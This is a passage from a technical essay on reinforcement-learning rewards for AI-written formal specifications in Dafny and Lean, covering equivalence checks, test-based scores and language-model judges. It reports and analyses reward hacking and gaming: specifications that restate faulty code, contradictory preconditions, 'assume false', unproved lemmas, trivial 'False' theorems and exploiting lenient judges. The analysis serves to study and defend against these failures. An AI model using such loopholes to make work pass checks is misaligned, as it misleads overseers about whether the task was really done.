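$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Post}(x, y) \Rightarrow y = P(x)$$

The upper statement is soundness, which ordinary verification already proves. The lower one requires any output that the specification allows to equal the code's output. To check it, a script builds a small comparison method. The listing is a lightly rewritten version of an example from Zeng and colleagues, which shows the comparison method for `Max`. `Max` returns the larger of two integers, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least `a`.

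```
method CompareMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var candidate: int := *;
  assume candidate >= a;
  var actual := Max(a, b);
  assert candidate == actual;
}
```

The first line of the body gives `candidate` an arbitrary value, so Dafny has to consider every integer. The `assume` line keeps only the values that the postcondition allows. The next line calls the real method, and the assertion requires the two results to be equal. The assertion fails here because, for inputs 3 and 5, the postcondition allows 3 but `Max` returns 5.

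Dafny ignores the code of a method it calls, so at the assertion it can assume only that `candidate` and `actual` both satisfy the postcondition. The comparison therefore tests whether the specification allows only one output for each input. If it does, and the code's output satisfies the specification, then the code must return that one output. Both conditions apply only to inputs that the precondition permits, so a narrower precondition makes both easier to prove.

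A specification that leaves a choice open fails. For example, the faithful specification of `Find` lets the method return any matching position and gets no reward, while the version that requires the first match passes.

The comparison can also fail for technical reasons. Zeng and colleagues tried the score on 50 expert-written Dafny programs and found problems in 14. One of the 14 swaps the first and last elements of an array, and they call its specification ambiguous because it doesn't require the array to keep its length. But the length of a Dafny array cannot change, so the clause they added, `a.Length == old(a).Length`, holds for any method. Presumably their script needs the clause because it compares the array with an arbitrary new one.

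### Wrong code with full marks

Any postcondition of the form `result == F(input)` passes the comparison, whatever `F` computes, because two values that both equal `F(input)` equal each other. The model only needs an `F` that Dafny can verify the code against, and the safest choice is the code itself, rewritten as a recursive function.

Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a non-empty list, and a model writes this:

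```
function Scan(s: seq<int>, n: nat): int
  requires n <= |s|
{
  if n == 0 then 0
  else if s[n-1] > Scan(s, n-1) then s[n-1]
  else Scan(s, n-1)
}

method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m == Scan(s, |s|)
{
  m := 0;
  for i := 0 to |s|
    invariant m == Scan(s, i)
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
  }
}
```

The code starts from 0 instead of the first element, so for [-5, -2, -9] it returns 0 when the correct answer is -2. `Scan` makes the same mistake in its first case. The invariant matches each pass of the loop to one step of the recursion, so Dafny can accept the method. The comparison succeeds because of the postcondition's form.

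| Code | Postcondition | Code verifies | One output per input | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least every element, and in the list | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct | At least every element | yes | no | no |
| Faulty | At least every element, and in the list | no | yes | no |
| Faulty | Equal to `Scan` | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is a success if the task is to describe existing code, because the specification describes that code exactly. But if the model also writes the code, the faulty pair gets the same score as the best one. The score doesn't depend on the request, so a method that always returns 0, with the postcondition `m == 0`, also gets full marks and is easier to prove than either pair.

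A specification that copies the program has an advantage even when the code is right. A good specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Only one list satisfies this for a given input, but Dafny usually needs a separate inductive lemma to prove that two such lists are equal. The postcondition `result == InsertionSort(s)` needs no lemma for the comparison.

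Zeng and colleagues give a real example in which the task is to count the ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The generated code starts from 1 and doubles it once for every player after the first. The postcondition requires the result to equal `exponential(2, |players|-1)`, a recursive function that performs the same multiplications. The code and the postcondition are therefore equivalent, but the code is wrong. It still passed 85% of the unit tests that a model had written along with the problem.

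Models also copy bugs from the code they are given into their specifications. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with a written request, without mentioning the faults. The verifier accepted the faulty program under 185 of the resulting specifications. A test-based classification put 74 of these down as too weak to expose the bug and 111 as specifying the program's wrong behaviour. An equivalence score would reject the weak ones, but it would accept any of the 111 that described the faulty program exactly.

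### A ban on recursion and a translation back

Claude 4 Sonnet translated the LeetCode problems into specifications for the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues told it to use only first-order logic (statements built from "for all", "there exists" and ordinary connectives) and no recursive definitions, so that the specifications would describe properties of the answer without revealing how to compute it. The ban on recursion would exclude `Scan`. AuXSpec's reward instead penalises specifications that compute the answer.

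The ban controls the form of a specification, not whether it is right. These clauses contain no recursion and describe the faulty `Largest` exactly:

```
ensures m >= 0
ensures m == 0 || m in s
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> m >= s[k]
```

Requiring a proof can also exclude a specification that follows the request and admit one that restates the program. In one of Wang, Chen and colleagues' examples, the request defines a growing rhombus recursively, adding all adjacent cells at each step, and asks for the number of cells. The code returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied that formula into the postcondition, and the verifier proved it immediately. When the model was also given the request, it wrote a recursive definition, and the verifier could not prove that the formula agreed with that definition.

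The benchmark's other safeguard translates the specification back into ordinary language. Grok 4 writes a problem description from the specification, and Claude 4 scores how well it matches the original request, from 0 to 100. The prompt tells Grok to imagine the least code that would satisfy the specification and describe the problem that code solves. This exposes loose specifications well. For example, one specification for checking a visitor's route through a museum listed only the four permitted answers, and Grok described a checker that approves every route.

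For `Scan`, the bug is revealed if Grok accounts for the starting value and writes "the largest number, or 0 if all are negative", but not if it writes only "the largest number". Zeng and colleagues report that 82.98% of a filtered set of good specifications survived the round trip. They don't report how often it catches bad ones, and two of their three printed examples are hard to interpret because the judge's stated reasons concern other problems. The tournament specification scored 5 out of 100 for reasons about revenues at a ski resort, and the museum specification scored 0 for reasons about mountain elevation. Either the judge compared the wrong texts or the paper prints the wrong judgements.

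### Equivalence to an expert specification

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) judges a model's specification against an expert's instead of against the code. The benchmark adapts 161 Python exercises to Lean. The model writes a specification from the description, without seeing the expert's, and then has to prove the two equivalent. It also has to write code and prove that the code satisfies the expert's specification. A specification that restates faulty code fails the equivalence test unless the expert made the same mistake. The test also rejects a specification stronger than the expert's, which Re:Form's one-way comparison would accept.

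CLEVER guards against copying in the opposite direction, from specification to code. In one problem, the program must decide whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most `w`. When the specification stated this as a single condition, GPT-4o copied the condition into its code, and the proof needed little more than unfolding definitions. Thakur and colleagues therefore write the expert specifications in non-computable form, as logical propositions that Lean cannot simply evaluate.

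For the palindrome problem, they replaced the condition with four implications, and GPT-4o's proof no longer compiled. However, the new version is weaker as printed. Two of the implications require a palindrome and a small enough sum whenever the result is true, and the other two are their contrapositives. None requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, so code that always returns false satisfies the specification.

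For some tasks, a specification can hardly avoid restating the algorithm. CLEVER specifies the Fibonacci numbers with a relation that uses the same recurrence as a recursive program, but in a form that Lean cannot run. Thakur and colleagues left out a problem on MD5 checksums, where the specification has to describe the exact computation and therefore restates the correct algorithm.

*VERINA* (2025), the paper behind the Verina benchmark, objects that CLEVER's scoring assumes a sound and complete reference, an assumption that often fails. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with three coding agents and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 expert specifications. CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) had already reported a flawed specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, that a program can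 satisfy by returning the empty list. A reward based on such a reference would give nothing to a correct specification and full marks to one that repeats the mistake.

Over three rounds of prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that passed the audit as valid for 159 problems, but it proved equivalence for only 67. Besides the problems with flawed references, another 13 had a sound reference that reflected a different reading of the description. The gap was smaller on Verina, where *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found 150 of 188 generated specifications equivalent to the reference and 169 correct or defensible.

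Sosso and colleagues also found a loophole in CLEVER's equivalence theorem. The theorem compares the sets of programs that satisfy each specification, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences. If the reference specification is unsatisfiable, a model could write `False` as its own specification, and the two would count as equivalent.

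### Benchmark results and the pull towards simple programs

In 2025 the best approaches solved one of CLEVER's 161 problems from start to finish. By the same criterion, Claude Opus 4.6 solved up to 59 in the 2026 audit, with better tools and more time. VeriEquivBench's published results come from 2025 models, and there seem to be no newer results. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75.81% of an older, simpler benchmark but none of VeriEquivBench's newly composed problems, even with four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent code and specification on those problems, at 2.65%. Given the progress on CLEVER, current models would probably do better on VeriEquivBench too.

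Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5's equivalent solutions often contained simplified code that did not do what the user had asked, and they call this hacking the reward. The evidence supports a weaker description, because they were testing GPT-5, not training it on the score, and their prompt asked for a program that verifies but did not mention equivalence. Simplified programs may be common among the equivalent solutions only because programs that do less are easier to specify exactly and prove. Training on the score would still select for these programs and make them more common.

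Specifications are much harder to write for programs with loops. When Wang, Chen and colleagues gave models correct C programs without the written requests, the verifier accepted about 61% of the specifications for programs without loops, 18% for those with single-level loops and 5% for those with nested loops. These specifications did not have to be exact, so the rates for an equivalence score would be lower.

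Suppose a task requires nested loops, and a model samples eight answers. Seven attempt the task, each with a 5% chance of earning the score, and one substitutes a simple formula. There is about a 70% chance that all seven attempts fail. If they do and the formula passes, GRPO gives the formula an advantage of about 2.6 and each attempt about -0.4, so the update favours the only answer that didn't attempt the task.

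### Training on equivalence

No published run appears to have rewarded a model for equivalence between its code and its specification. Zeng and colleagues came close when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write specifications for existing code. They rewarded it for matching or exceeding a reference specification, as in Re:Form, and recorded the equivalence score without rewarding it. The rewarded measure reached 54% on validation problems, but almost none of the specifications became equivalent to the code. The references were incomplete, so a specification could match its reference and still be far from an exact description of the code. The equivalence score was too low to fall noticeably, so this run can't show whether the reward did any harm.

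*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used equivalence to a reference as the reward when training models to translate mathematical problems into Lean. It rewarded a translation only if Lean could derive it from the reference and the reference from it. Over 450 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347, and its average score on three benchmarks rose from 0.258 to 0.303. The benchmarks used the same equivalence check, so they were not an independent measure. The check also allowed only a simple automatic proof search, which can reject a correct translation if its equivalence takes several steps to prove. The reward may therefore have favoured translations worded like the reference, which would also have raised the benchmark scores.

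## Narrowed preconditions and unsatisfiable assumptions

An equivalence proof, like any other proof about a specification, applies only to inputs that the precondition permits. A model that writes the specification also chooses those inputs. If it replaces a precondition $\mathrm{Pre}$ with a stronger one $\mathrm{Pre}'$, so that $\mathrm{Pre}'(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}(x)$, the specification covers fewer inputs, and

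$$(\mathrm{Pre} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}) \;\Rightarrow\; (\mathrm{Pre}' \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post})$$

Strengthening a postcondition makes a specification stronger, but strengthening a precondition makes it weaker, because the program may then return any output on the newly excluded inputs. A program that satisfies the original specification therefore also satisfies the one with the narrower precondition, but the converse generally fails.

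In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition. A verifier assumes the precondition and looks for an execution that breaks one of the program's obligations. If no input is allowed, no such execution exists, so every proof succeeds, including the proofs that array indices stay in bounds and that loops terminate, which Dafny requires even when the postcondition is `true`.

### One contradiction, several scores

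Here is such a specification for `Max`:

```
requires a.Length > 5
requires a.Length < 3
ensures m == 7
```

Dafny accepts it, so it counts as a proof success. The next table compares it with two other specifications. "Non-empty only" has the precondition `requires a.Length > 0` and ensures that the result is an element of the array and at least as large as every element. The mutants are the four changes to `Max` from the section on mutation scores. The table shows the results if Dafny finds every proof it needs.

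| Score | Contradictory | Non-empty only | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof success | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Subset reward, exact reference | none | none | full |
| Spectests rejected | 0/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| SpecRL reward before safeguards | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Mutants caught | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Equivalence of code and specification | passes | passes | passes |

The subset reward of Yan and colleagues withholds the strength credit because the generated precondition must admit every input that the reference admits, but the separate verification reward still gives credit. The precondition check is essential here, since a model could pair the two conflicting clauses with an exact postcondition and pass the postcondition check. The protection also depends on the reference having a satisfiable precondition. If the reference's precondition were contradictory, both checks would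 pass for any generated specification, and Dafny would have accepted the reference without revealing the problem.

In SpecRL, the contradictory specification allows every altered output, so it earns nothing from the spectests. It still earns 0.50 before the safeguards, while an honest attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. It is also safer than `ensures true`, which can fail on a bounds or termination check. If the contradictory specification always verifies, an honest specification that rejects half the spectests must verify at least 55% of the time to earn as much on average. An exact specification must verify at least 37.5% of the time.

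If the safeguard that Huang and colleagues use against clauses such as `requires false` works by matching text, it misses the two clauses above, each of which is reasonable by itself. Comparing the bounds on `a.Length` would catch this pair but not the following one:

```
requires a.Length > 0
requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] < 0
```

The first clause holds for any non-empty array, and the second holds for an empty one. They conflict only because `Max` takes an array of natural numbers, which cannot be negative. Detecting the conflict requires reasoning about types and quantifiers, so the verifier should check for it.

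The contradictory specification gets a program-mutation score of zero because Dafny accepts the mutants as well as the original, even the mutant that reads `a[1]` from an array of length 1. The score is much less sensitive to a precondition that is merely too narrow. For `changeCase`, removing such a precondition raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

The equivalence check of Zeng and colleagues gives the contradictory specification full marks. Their comparison method assumes the preconditions as well as the postconditions, so for this specification it would be:

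```
method CompareMax(a: array<nat>)
{
  var candidate: int := *;
  assume a.Length > 5;
  assume a.Length < 3;
  assume candidate == 7;
  var actual := Max(a);
  assert candidate == actual;
}
```

After the second `assume`, Dafny can prove anything, including the final assertion. Ordinary verification of `Max` succeeds for the same reason, so both directions of the equivalence hold vacuously. Zeng and colleagues say that their automated process has no false positives, but their description includes no check that the preconditions can be satisfied, and without such a check this pair is a false positive. Their translation back into ordinary language might expose it if the translating model detects the conflict. This loophole was deduced from the score's definition, not observed in a training run.

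### Excluding the awkward inputs

A model can also exclude a few inputs and specify the rest correctly. Suppose it writes `ensures m in a[..]` for `Max` without accounting for empty arrays. Dafny rejects the program because the code returns -1 for an empty array, which has no elements. The right fix is to restrict the clause to non-empty arrays and add another clause for the empty one. Adding `requires a.Length > 0` also makes the proof succeed, and it spares the model from specifying what the method does with an empty array.

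In SpecRL this shortcut costs only the tests on the excluded inputs. Let $q$ be the share of spectests whose input lies outside the precondition. A specification that is otherwise exact rejects a share $1 - q$, and a verified answer earns

$$1 - 0.5\,q$$

For `Max`, one test in four uses the empty array, so excluding it lowers the reward by 0.125. The narrower specification therefore has the higher expected reward if the full one verifies less than 87.5% as often. With SpecRL's default of five tested inputs, excluding one lowers the reward by 0.10. If no test uses the excluded input, $q$ is zero, and any gain in provability gives the narrower specification the higher expected reward.

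Some exclusions are correct. When Yan and colleagues tested their trained model on six bug patterns from Python-style code, its specifications made hidden requirements explicit, such as non-empty inputs and non-zero divisors. SpecRL gives little or no penalty to a precondition that only prevents crashes. Its pipeline has the language model revise any proposed input on which the program fails, so crashing inputs should not reach the tests.

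SpecRL's reward can penalize other legitimate preconditions. A binary search runs without error on an unsorted array and may return -1 for a number that is present. If some of SpecRL's tests use such arrays, a specification that requires sorted input gets no credit for those tests, while one that describes the search's accidental behaviour on unsorted arrays does. The reward can therefore lead a model to write preconditions that are too broad as well as ones that are too narrow.

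Some evidence suggests that machine-written preconditions exclude inputs they should cover. Zeng and colleagues tried to run the existing unit tests on 1,011 of their translated Dafny programs. Verification errors prevented this in 62 cases (about 6%), apparently because the tests violated the preconditions. These programs came from prompting rather than from training on a score.

No reported run has measured whether training narrows preconditions. In one example from Re:Form, `findPrincess`, the model trained on proof success widened the precondition instead. It dropped the reference's restriction to grids that contain a `p`, because its postcondition was too weak to need the restriction. Weakening the postcondition and narrowing the precondition both make a proof easier, and a reward for proof success alone does little to favor either. A strength score that examines only postconditions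 would favor narrowing the precondition.

Yan and colleagues had to close a related loophole in their measure of novel postconditions. A model could write `requires a.Length > 0` and then repeat the condition as `ensures a.Length > 0`. The repeated clause doesn't constrain the result, but it rules out input-output pairs with an empty array, so it counted as novel. They fixed this by adding the generated precondition to both sides of the comparison. A contradictory precondition can't make a postcondition count as novel either, because it makes both sides false.

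### Assumptions inside the body

A model can also assume what it cannot prove. Putting `assume false;` at the start of a method has the same effect on the method's proof as a contradictory precondition, but callers cannot see it. They would have to prove `false` before calling a method with `requires false`, but they can call a method with `assume false` in its body without proving anything extra and rely on its whole postcondition.

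This lets a body assumption earn much more reward under most scores. A model can write the exact specification of `Max`, skip the proof and still pass the verifier, the subset reward, all four spectests and the equivalence check. If the model also writes the code, that code can be wrong and still pass. Only the mutation score drops to zero, provided the scorer keeps the assumption when it verifies the mutants. A weaker assumption, such as `assume a.Length > 0;`, hides only the empty-array case in the same way.

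SpecRL's ban on `assume` statements leaves other ways to avoid a proof. The attribute `{:verify false}` turns verification off for a method, and a lemma without a body acts as an axiom:

```
lemma Trust()
  ensures false
```

Calling the unproved lemma `Trust()` inside a method makes every later claim provable, though some Dafny versions warn about the missing proof. SpecRL's rule against changing the program might catch the call, depending on whether added lemmas count as changes. Dafny's `audit` command lists many kinds of unproved assumptions, so it is a better basis for a filter than a search for one keyword. However, it would not flag two conflicting `requires` clauses, because they are ordinary parts of a specification.

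A ban on assumptions must apply to the model's output before the scorer adds its own code, which may use assumptions legitimately. Zeng and colleagues' comparison methods need `assume` to describe the arbitrary output, and Spec-Harness uses similar statements to fix inputs.

### Checks and their limits

The simplest check for an unsatisfiable precondition is to find one input that satisfies it. A scorer can evaluate the precondition on its test inputs, and a single success rules out a contradiction. If none satisfies it, the scorer can use a solver to search for one that does, although solvers often return no answer when the precondition contains quantifiers. This check doesn't measure how much the precondition excludes. For example, `requires a.Length == 1` passes, even though it leaves the loop in `Max` with almost nothing to do.

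*Spec-Harness* measures how many valid inputs a precondition admits and how many invalid ones it rejects. An input counts as valid if a reference implementation returns normally on it and as invalid if the implementation fails. Both scores agreed fairly well with two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 and 0.70).

The scores have to be read together. A contradictory precondition gets full marks for rejecting invalid inputs and, because the postcondition never applies, for accepting correct outputs. It scores zero for admitting valid inputs and for rejecting altered outputs.

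Spec-Harness normally scores a specification on five valid input-output pairs, chosen to cover the method's branches. The pairs are therefore likely to include a case like the empty array in `Max`, but they can easily miss an excluded input that has no branch of its own. Even an otherwise perfect specification that excludes one of the five inputs scores 1 for accepting correct outputs and about 0.8 for rejecting altered ones. It still meets the targets of 0.75 in the experiment with coding agents.

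Its definition of "valid" also has the problem described for binary search, since an unsorted array causes no failure. For 55 of the 120 methods in one of its benchmarks, no input made the method fail, so those methods can't be used to test whether a precondition is too broad.

Another check is to verify a caller:

```
method CallMax()
{
  var a := new nat[] [3, 1, 4, 1, 5];
  var m := Max(a);
  assert m == 5;
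}
```

Dafny must prove the precondition of `Max` wherever `Max` is called, so a call fails to verify if the precondition is contradictory. The scorer has to supply the caller, because a caller with its own contradictory precondition verifies whatever it calls. A caller that passes a fixed array tests the precondition only on that array, whereas verifying a caller that accepts every input the user cares about proves that the precondition covers them all. Neither caller detects an assumption in the body of `Max`. A proof can also fail when the precondition is not too narrow, because Dafny cannot always prove what is true. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Dafny could not use a precondition about the members of a sequence until they replaced it with an equivalent one about positions.

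Vacuity detection comes from model checking, which verifies hardware designs and other systems by exploring their possible states. The property "every request eventually receives a grant" is trivially true of a design in which no request ever occurs. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer et al., 1997) reported that about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these cases always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) extended the method to a richer logic. The extended method replaces part of a formula with `true` or `false`, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part did not affect the result.

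The crudest check for contradictory assumptions in a Dafny method replaces the whole postcondition with `false` and reruns the verifier, keeping the body and invariants. If Dafny still accepts the method, no execution that satisfies the method's assumptions returns. This catches contradictory preconditions and `assume false` in the body. If the proof fails, the assumptions may still be contradictory, but a contradiction that Dafny cannot find usually does not help it prove the original postcondition either.

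Testing one clause at a time finds subtler cases. Zeng and colleagues show a specification that Claude wrote for a method that takes a sequence of elevations and, for each query, returns the next position from which the path descends, or -1 if there is none. The precondition requires that the elevations never decrease, so the correct answer to every query is -1. The precondition is satisfiable, and code that always returns -1 would pass the equivalence check. But one clause describes only results other than -1, so replacing its conclusion with `false` leaves it true. Testing that clause exposes the conflict, whether the sorting requirement came from the request or from the model.

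Clause-by-clause detection works only on clauses that are present. If a model adds `requires a.Length > 0` to the exact specification of `Max`, the clause about empty arrays becomes vacuous and the check flags it. If the model also deletes that clause, the check flags nothing. A penalty for vacuous clauses could therefore teach a model to delete such clauses and keep the narrow precondition.

Detecting a narrow precondition therefore requires a description of the intended inputs from a source other than the model. That description can be hard to get right. Experts who reviewed specifications from AuXSpec found that the remaining errors were in the predicate that defines valid inputs.

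## Language-model judges of faithfulness to a written request

A user's written request may be the only description of the intended behaviour that does not come from the model being trained. A proof cannot show that a specification matches the request, because proofs relate formal statements and the request is in ordinary language. A reader has to compare the two and decide whether they mean the same thing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out that when a model translates mathematics into Lean, Lean determines exactly whether a statement compiles, and only its meaning needs a judge or a human reviewer. Training requires thousands of these judgments, so the reader is usually another language model.

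AuXSpec combines judges with tests, and some projects use judges only to filter tasks. Most runs that rely on a judge alone to check meaning are in mathematics. The model turns a written problem into a Lean statement, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. The statement's hypotheses correspond to a precondition and its conclusion to a postcondition, but there is no program to check against them, so the model is penalized for a false statement only if the judge detects it.

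### Direct comparison, back-translation and scoring by parts

The simplest judge is a model that is given both the request and the formal statement and is asked whether they match. In back-translation, which Zeng and colleagues used, a model writes a description from the formal statement alone, and that description is compared with the request. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) added a third design, LeanScorer, which splits the problem into premises and conclusions and grades each one. A major mismatch in any of them sets the whole score to zero.

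They compared the three designs' judgments with human labels on Chinese university entrance exam problems, using DeepSeek-V3 in every role. Precision is the share of accepted translations that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful translations the judge accepted.

| Design | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 73% | 100% |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% |

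If the direct judge were used as a reward, about one in four of the translations it accepted would be unfaithful. Back-translation would reward fewer unfaithful translations, but it would also give no reward to half of the faithful ones.

Back-translation also has its own failure mode. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) rewarded a model when the back-translated text resembled the original problem. In some cases the back-translator returned the original problem word for word, which earned a perfect reward regardless of the Lean statement's quality. The evaluation score came from the same back-translator, so it could not reveal this failure.

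Newer judges still make many mistakes on hard material. The judge in *ProofPatch* (2026) was right on 84.5% of Lean statements overall, but only 40 of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful were actually unfaithful. Expert-written references, an alternative to these judges, also contain errors. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to Re:Form) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics.

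### FormaRL's reward and its ablations

*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 859 problems from these two sets without using the reference translations. A translation earned 1 if Lean compiled it and a judge, DeepSeek-V3, called it equivalent to the problem, and 0 otherwise. The scoring program removed comments before the judge saw the translation. After GRPO training, 26.15% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProofNet translations passed both checks, up from 4.04%. The judge in this evaluation was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model than DeepSeek-V3.

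They then removed each half of the reward in turn, with these results on ProofNet:

| Reward | Compiles | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
| Compilation only | 100% | 0% |

Without the compilation check, the model copied sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge's prompt said to reject statements in a strange format, yet the judge accepted three quarters of these answers. Without the judge, the model wrote much the same trivial statement for every problem. The printed example is for a problem about complex functions:

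```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The name sounds like the problem, but the statement is just `False`. None of the answers in either ablation passed both checks.

An example from training with the full reward is more worrying. The problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function with a constant imaginary part is constant. In abridged form, the model wrote:

```
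theorem prove_f_is_constant {f : ℂ → ℂ}
  (h_f_holomorphic : ∀ z U, IsOpen U ∧ ...)
  (h_im_constant : ∀ z w, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w)) :
  ∀ z1 z2, f z1 = f z2 := sorry
```

The hypothesis `h_im_constant` holds for every function, since equal numbers have equal imaginary parts. The hypothesis `h_f_holomorphic` asserts, among other things, that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false, so the theorem is vacuous. The hypotheses' names describe what the problem asked for, but their bodies don't. Huang, Jin and colleagues present this as a typical output but don't report the judge's verdict on it.

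### What a weaker judge changed

Huang, Jin and colleagues also trained a model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. The next table compares the two models' results, in per cent, on 1,000 undergraduate problems from outside the training set, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grading both.

| Training judge | Compiles, 1 attempt | Passes both, 1 attempt | Compiles, 16 attempts | Passes both, 16 attempts |
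|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 9.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.5 | 11.7 | 79.8 | 31.3 |

With the weaker judge, more of the model's translations compiled, but the share of compiling translations that passed on a single attempt fell from 52% to 41%. If the model had learned to satisfy its training judge, that share should have risen, because the same judge graded the translations.

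The judges' error rates suggest a duller explanation. Let $r$ be the share of faithful translations that a judge accepts and $s$ the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Among translations that compile, a faithful one earns $r$ on average and an unfaithful one $1 - s$, so faithfulness is worth

$$r - (1 - s) = r + s - 1$$

On ProofNet, FormaRL measured the rates at which two judges accept faithful translations ($r$) and reject unfaithful ones ($s$). DeepSeek-V3, the stronger judge, had $r = 0.768$ and $s = 0.935$, and Qwen had $r = 0.786$ and $s = 0.797$. Among translations that compile, faithfulness therefore raises the expected reward by 0.70 with DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.58 with Qwen. An unfaithful translation that compiles has an expected reward of 0.06 with DeepSeek-V3 and about three times as much, 0.20, with Qwen.

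Even these error rates are probably optimistic, because the wrong translations in the test were made by deliberately altering correct ones. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark whose wrong translations include many real mistakes by a translation model. On that benchmark, the same Qwen judge rejected only 32% of the wrong translations.

### The manual review

Huang, Jin and colleagues looked for judge gaming by reviewing 100 samples from the trained model and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an earlier translation model. The acceptance rates below cover only the translations that compiled.

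| Model | Reviewers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% |
| Trained with FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% |

The judge's scores were about 12 points too high for both models. Since training had not increased this error, the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking.

That conclusion is fair, but the review could have missed a sizable effect. With about 100 translations per model, the difference between the two gaps is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, so training could have raised undeserved acceptance by some ten points without a detectable change. The judge's percentages also equal the ratios of the published results for 16 attempts (33.6/66.7 for the trained model), which suggests that they come from the full test set and not from the translations that people reviewed. The judge in this comparison was Qwen, whereas training used DeepSeek-V3.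 Training was also short, at about 10,000 translations (three passes over 859 problems with four answers each).

Huang, Jin and colleagues also regraded another trained model on the undergraduate problems. Its lead over RAutoformalizer was 2.4 points with Qwen as judge, 1.1 with GPT-4o and 0.3 with DeepSeek-V3. This is further evidence against gaming, because a model that had learned which errors DeepSeek-V3 misses should have done best with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. But it also weakens the claim of progress, since a 0.3-point lead on 1,000 problems is a difference of only three problems.

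### Adding the verdict to the reward, or training the judge

Yu and colleagues also trained a translation model with GRPO, but they added the two checks together, giving a translation 1 point for compiling and 1 for a favourable verdict from the judge. Each of the degenerate strategies from FormaRL's ablations would receive half the maximum reward, whereas under FormaRL's joint condition they receive zero. Suppose an honest attempt compiles half the time and satisfies the judge 40% of the time. It would score 0.9 on average, less than the 1 point for a trivial statement that always compiles.

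On the entrance problems, 88% of the model's translations compiled and 45% also passed LeanScorer, so the model did not collapse into either strategy. But it sometimes wrote out the problem's conditions and then ended the statement with `: True`, which leaves nothing to prove. LeanScorer occasionally passed such statements, which shows that a vacuous statement can satisfy a judge that checks each part. An earlier translation model, Kimina, also wrote them, so the reward may not have caused them.

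In a second stage, Yu and colleagues trained the model to prefer translations that a prover could prove, provided they had passed both checks. The prover then solved 18.0% of the problems when given the model's translations and 13.7% when given the human-written ones. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that the prover was poorly adapted to the human style and that some wrong translations had passed the checks. Preferring provable statements also favours easy ones, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the prover already solved 15.6% from the model's translations before the second stage.

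Peng and colleagues instead trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreeing with expert labels on 4,000 translations. After training, their 32-billion-parameter judge rejected 85.6% of wrong translations, up from 75.2%, but accepted 88.4% of correct ones, down from 96.0%. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile when the judge is used as a reward, because a model can exploit wrongful acceptances but not wrongful rejections.

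They resampled translations up to 200 times, until one compiled and the judge accepted it, but did not train the translation model against this judge. In a manual check of 50 problems, 38% of translations were correct with a single attempt, 54% with resampling until the statement compiled, and 84% when the judge also had to accept it. Resampling still gives bad translations repeated chances to pass. If the judge wrongly accepts 14.4% of bad translations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad attempts gets through is $1 - 0.856^{10}$, or about 79%.

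Chen and colleagues trained a model against a judge from CriticLean. Human reviewers accepted 86.1% of the model's miniF2F translations and 69.4% of its ProofNet translations, while the training judge accepted 92.2% and 69.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was therefore about six points too high on miniF2F and matched the reviewers' on ProofNet, so severe gaming is unlikely. A second judge's scores also rose during training, but that judge was not fully independent because the reward included its grades of the model's self-criticism.

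### Judge gaming in medicine and science

The clearest measurements of judge gaming come from work outside formal specification. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., ICML 2026) trained models to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and during training a judge decided which criteria the answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but played no part in training. The three panel models come from different model families, although OpenAI developed both GPT-5.4 and the two training judges.

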